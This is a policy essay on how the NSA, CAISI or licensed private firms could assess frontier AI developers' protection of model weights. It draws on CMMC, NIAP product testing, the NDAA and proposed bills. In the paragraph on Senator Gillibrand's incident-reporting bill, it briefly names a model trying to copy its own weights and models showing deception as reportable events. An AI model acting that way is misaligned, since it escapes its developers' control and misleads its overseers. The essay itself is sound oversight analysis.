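Even with enough examiners, the NSA would need a standard to measure a developer against and someone to act on the result. Two Pentagon programs that have little to do with AI already have both. One certifies the cybersecurity of the department's contractors. In the other, the NSA oversees tests of security products that agencies want to buy.

### Certifying contractors

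The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check how well contractors protect the sensitive but unclassified information it gives them. It began adding CMMC requirements to new contracts in November 2025.

Level 1 companies check themselves every year against 15 basic rules. Level 2 has 110 requirements from NIST, and for the more sensitive contracts a private firm examines the company against them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to protect against state hackers, and government employees from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center examine the company. The center also examines the private firms' security before they can certify companies.

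The result goes into a Pentagon database, which contracting officers check before awarding a contract. A company without the required level cannot win the contract, but one that scores at least 80% and meets certain essential requirements can get a conditional pass and 180 days to fix the rest.

The Pentagon had learned not to rely on contractors' self-assessments. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was minus 142 (missing safeguards subtract points, so scores can be negative). MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

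The current CMMC would be a poor check on a frontier AI developer because it covers only the machines that handle the Pentagon's information and those that protect them. A developer could do its Pentagon work on a small separate network, get that network certified, and leave its training cluster out of the assessment. The rules also exempt contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, which might include some chatbot subscriptions.

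### Testing security products

The NSA already oversees security testing of commercial products through the National Information Assurance Partnership. For each type of product, such as a firewall or a phone, the partnership's staff publish a set of requirements called a protection profile. The manufacturer pays a private laboratory to test the product against the profile, and the NSA's staff check the laboratory's work. Once the product passes, after any necessary fixes, it goes on a public list. Agencies generally have to choose from this list when they buy security products for national security systems.

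About 30 countries also recognize one another's certificates, so a German agency can accept a firewall that an American laboratory tested. But the arrangement covers only fairly modest levels of testing, and each government can require its own tests for higher levels.

### What the AI channels lack

| Program | Who examines | Standard | Who gets the result | Cost of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
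| Contractor certification, Level 3 | Government assessment center | 134 published requirements | The Pentagon and the company | No contract |
| Product evaluation | A private laboratory, with the NSA checking its work | A published profile for each type of product | Everyone, if the product passes | No sales for national security systems |
| Free penetration tests | Software that the company launches | None | The company, though the NSA learns of some results | None |
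| Classified model tests | Government experts | A classified test of hacking ability | The government | A high score can mean up to 30 days of early government access |

Neither of the first two programs lets an examiner inspect a company without its consent, but a company that refuses loses the sale. The NSA's AI channels have no customer whose purchase depends on the result, so a developer that ignores the guidance or never runs a penetration test loses nothing unless someone steals its model.

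The Pentagon could make its purchases depend on a developer's security, but it has less leverage over a frontier developer than over a company that makes submarine valves, because the frontier developer earns most of its money from other customers and the military has few substitutes for its models.

### Help with the highest security levels

Some proposals would give developers more help without requiring a finding about their security. RAND's 2024 study recommended that developers hire outside red teams that can imitate the attackers they worry about. It also judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so. The NSA is an obvious source of that help, but a developer could accept all of this help without anyone deciding whether it had reached SL5.

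President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly calls for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with developers on protecting their technology from hackers and insiders. The NSA could take part as one of those agencies. The plan also calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. This is a more useful step toward assessment, but those data centers are meant for military and intelligence work. For frontier models in general, CAISI would lead evaluations of national security risks, and these evaluations concern what the models can do.

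The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* argues that because these companies increasingly work with the laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons, a spy trying only to steal an AI model might appear to be scouting nuclear systems. The government could then respond much more forcefully than the theft deserved. Designation would give developers threat intelligence and help after an attack, but the proposal includes no inspection and no particular role for the NSA.

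It might also help a developer get a government red team. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, already attacks the networks of critical infrastructure organizations that ask it to. In 2022 its red team broke into one large organization's network and moved between several sites undetected. A prompt for a second form of identification stopped the team from reaching one sensitive system. CISA published the lessons without naming the organization.

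An exercise like that at an AI developer would reveal far more about its security than another guidance document. To turn the exercise into an assessment, CISA would have to agree on a pass mark with the developer beforehand and give the result to someone who could act on it. CISA would probably also need the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers to test for SL4 or SL5.

### Security rules for AI the Pentagon buys

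Congress has already ordered something closer to an assessment, but it gave the job to the Pentagon. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to write a security framework for the AI his department buys and make contractors follow it. The framework must cover theft, tampering and insider threats. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to what national security systems get, with priority for the most capable AI.

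The provision could reach much further into a developer than CMMC does. It covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" of its development, which Congress said include model weights, source code, training data and training methods. The developer keeps the same weights in its commercial data center, so there is a good argument that it would have to protect them there too. The provision probably would not cover an unreleased model that the Pentagon has not bought, although it might cover many of the methods behind that model if they were also used in an earlier one that the Pentagon did buy.

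Congress did not say who would check developers' compliance, but it told the Pentagon to build on existing frameworks, including CMMC, as far as feasible. If the Pentagon does so, private firms could assess developers at the lower levels, and the government's assessment center could assess them at the highest. The section does not mention the NSA, but the most stringent requirements are benchmarked to national security systems. The NSA director is the National Manager for those systems, so it would be odd not to consult him.

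Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for section 1513, argues that the provision closes a dangerous gap in how the military protects its AI, and that purchasing rules give vendors a market reason to build in security from the start. The second argument is plausible for a developer that wants to keep its Pentagon business, but one that has lost or given up that business would have no such reason.

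The Pentagon could also write a weak framework. Congress requires it to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the legal research organization LawAI, cites a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". It suggests that Congress may have to check persistently that the department takes the risks seriously. The department owed the defense committees a progress update by 16 June 2026 but did not have to publish it.

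### Reporting a theft within 72 hours

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would require frontier developers that supply the military to report security incidents. A developer would have 72 hours after discovery to report stolen model weights, tampering with training data or a compromise of its suppliers. It would also have to report credible evidence of an attempted theft, including by a model trying to copy its own weights. It would have seven days to report newly discovered weaknesses and worrying model behavior, such as deception or a jump in hacking ability.

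These duties cover the developer's security and the behavior of its models, including models the Pentagon doesn't buy. A contractor would have to report on any model it "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided". It would therefore have to report a break-in at its training cluster, even if it had never released the stolen model. In that respect the bill is broader than section 1513.

The head of the NSA's AI Security Center would help write the guidance on what to report, and the defense secretary would send the center every report. These reports would give the center a much better picture of attacks on developers than it gets from voluntary exchanges. It could see, for instance, that the same group had tried to bribe employees at two companies.

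The bill wouldn't give the center or anyone else the power to examine a developer, though, and a company that never noticed the theft of its weights would have nothing to report. Both the 72-hour rule and the seven-day rule seem to cover a serious flaw that could let someone copy the weights. The guidance would have to settle which applies, and the shorter period makes more sense because a thief may need only minutes to copy them.

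### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in a statement that the draft put ideas from the company's June policy framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

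In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that well-resourced governments will want to steal model weights and that transparency alone is no longer enough. Under its proposed framework, developers would have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders. They would also publish a general description of their security program, give a designated agency the details on request, and regularly test their own defenses.

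An agency that could ask for the details would get more information than any NSA channel now provides, but the company would still be examining itself. The agency might receive an honest account of the controls on the weights and never learn that an engineer had switched one off. The MORSECORP case is a good reason to want an outsider to inspect the controls.

The draft also provides for independent evaluators, who would assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, praises the provisions on companies' security but objects that the evaluators could certify themselves. The Commerce Department would be in charge but could never set standards for the evaluators. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department's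 judgment. Hashim describes no role for the NSA.

Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself against a capricious executive branch. That worry is understandable given the export controls and the supply-chain designation, but it is a better reason to limit what the government can do with a bad security finding than to leave the examiners without standards. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

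### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him explaining that, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

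In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The others were risk assessments, testing and auditing, and two measures to slow AI development. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and that a recent White House accord had advocated similar steps. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

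Amodei is mainly concerned with what AI systems might do, not with who might steal them. Still, an evaluator with an employee's access could learn a lot about security, including how the company operates in an ordinary week, which a visiting team might never see. For example, the evaluator could ask for the weights and see who had to approve the request, or check the access logs for a week in which the company reported no problems.

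Giving someone that access also gives foreign intelligence services one more person to recruit. An evaluator from a small research group may not have had the background check a government examiner would have, and the evaluator and the group may not know how to investigate a state hacker. The plan doesn't depend on the NSA, but the agency could help vet the evaluators and tell them what to look for.

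### Three ways to run an assessment

None of these proposals would have the NSA examine a frontier developer and issue a finding. Congress could give the NSA that job or a supporting role in someone else's assessment.

| Question | The NSA assesses | CAISI assesses with the NSA's help | Private firms assess to an NSA standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tries to steal the weights? | The NSA's red team | CAISI staff and specialists on loan from the NSA | Security companies with a license |
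| How much do they know about state hackers? | The most | A lot, if the NSA shares it | What the NSA puts in the standard |
| Who decides whether the developer passes? | The NSA director | CAISI's director | The firm, with the NSA checking a sample |
| Who could read the full finding? | People with clearances | People with clearances, for the secret parts | Customers who agree to keep it confidential |
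| What is the main weakness? | The examiner also spies | CAISI has little experience of breaking into companies | The developer probably pays the examiner |

#### The NSA assesses

An NSA team could base its attack on a foreign service's operation that the agency had recently watched. No private firm could do that, which is the main reason to give the NSA the job. The agency also has no audit business, so it could fail a developer without losing a client. The government has already taken a step in this direction with the classified model tests. Ropes & Gray calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of what commercial AI can do.

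The conflict with the NSA's spying and the shortage of suitable staff are serious problems, and there is also a political one. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that a government checkpoint for AI models "will inevitably become a tool of political power". Its warning is about permission to release a model, which a security finding need not affect. But after Anthropic's supply-chain designation, a developer would fear that the government could misuse a classified finding even more easily, since outsiders could not check it.

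A developer that had just refused the NSA early access to a model might also blame a bad assessment result on that refusal, and the agency could not easily disprove the claim.

#### A civilian agency assesses with the NSA's help

CAISI could be responsible for the finding, while the NSA supplied attack scenarios and lent it specialists for the weeks of the test. The specialists would leave their notes with CAISI when they returned to the NSA. This would not remove the conflict with the NSA's spying, but fewer NSA staff would know the developer's weaknesses. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum divided model testing similarly, making CAISI's predecessor the developers' main contact and having the NSA run the classified tests.

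Developers might find this easier to accept. Five already have testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI published a policy framework in June 2026 that would strengthen CAISI as the government's "premier institution" for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI had evaluations of the models' abilities in mind, so its support might not extend to a team trying to steal its weights.

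A House proposal could provide the money. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would formally authorize CAISI and give it $100 million a year. The 21 examiners in the earlier estimate would cost about a tenth of that.

Britain has tested its banks in a broadly similar way since 2014. The Bank of England oversees the tests and sees the results, private firms imitate real attackers, and the cybersecurity arm of the spy agency GCHQ can comment on whether the threats are realistic. But the Bank of England already had authority over the banks, while CAISI, like the NSA, depends on developers' consent.

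CAISI would also have to learn how to examine companies, not only models. The NSA would be lending specialists from the same small pool it needs for its own work, and would be tempted to keep the best. It might also withhold its most secret attack methods, and CAISI could then issue a confident finding on SL4 without knowing what it had missed.

#### Private firms assess to an NSA standard

The NSA could write the requirements for guarding model weights, let approved firms examine the developers, and repeat a few of the examinations to check the firms' work. It already oversees this kind of arrangement for firewalls. Its intelligence officers would have no reason to enter a developer's offices, and a handful of experts could cover the whole industry. Customers and regulators outside the Pentagon could also use the requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the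 state and international frameworks it examined require developers to protect their model weights.

But firms that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient with their clients. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", Hashim reports. Bullock was criticizing a bill that set no standards for evaluators, so an NSA standard would answer part of his objection, though a lenient firm could still apply a good standard carelessly.

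The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Obernolte and Trahan draft, has some remedies, including standards and licenses for evaluators, which Hashim contrasts with Anthropic's self-certification. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the evaluators remained independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and unauthorized access to model weights would count as a critical safety incident. A further remedy would be for the NSA or CAISI to assign an examining firm to each developer, even if the developer still paid for the examination.

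None of this would give a private firm a spy agency's knowledge. Only cleared people could read a standard that contained the NSA's best information. Without that information, the firms could test defenses against cybercrime syndicates and insiders but would be guessing about the best state hackers.

The three designs could be combined on the model of CMMC, in which private firms handle the middle level and government examiners the top one. Licensed firms could assess developers at SL2 and SL3, where the attack methods are mostly public. CAISI and the NSA could then examine the few that aimed for SL4 or SL5, perhaps once every year or two. This seems better than any of the three designs alone, because it would reserve the people with the scarcest skills for the work that needs them. Government examiners would also not spend time on developers that had failed at SL3.

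### Who could rely on a secret finding

A Pentagon official with a clearance could read a classified finding and act on it, but a bank in Frankfurt could not. Even if the NSA shared the finding with a close ally such as Britain through intelligence channels, the ally could not pass it on to a hospital that used the model.

The government could publish a single line saying that a developer had reached SL3 on a certain date, and keep the methods and weaknesses secret. The NSA's public list of tested products works roughly like this, but readers can also look up the requirements each product had to meet. If the standard were secret, readers would learn only that the NSA was satisfied.

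Some foreign customers would not find that reassuring. In 2013, press reports based on Snowden's documents said that the NSA had planted a weakness in a NIST standard for generating the random numbers used in encryption. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later withdrew it. CAISI is part of NIST, so customers who remember the episode might distrust its findings too if NSA staff helped produce them. They would probably trust a published standard more, particularly if a firm from their own country carried out the tests.

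Publishing results also helps thieves. If a list showed that one developer had reached SL3 and another only SL2, a criminal group would know which to attack first. Publishing only the passes would reduce this risk a little, although a developer missing from the list would still attract attention. Before publishing the first list, the government could give each developer a few months to fix the weaknesses the examiners found.

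A published pass would create a different problem if companies used it to avoid liability after a theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". The same rule would suit a security assessment. A developer's systems can change soon afterwards, so a customer who loses data in a later break-in should still be able to ask a court whether the developer took reasonable care.
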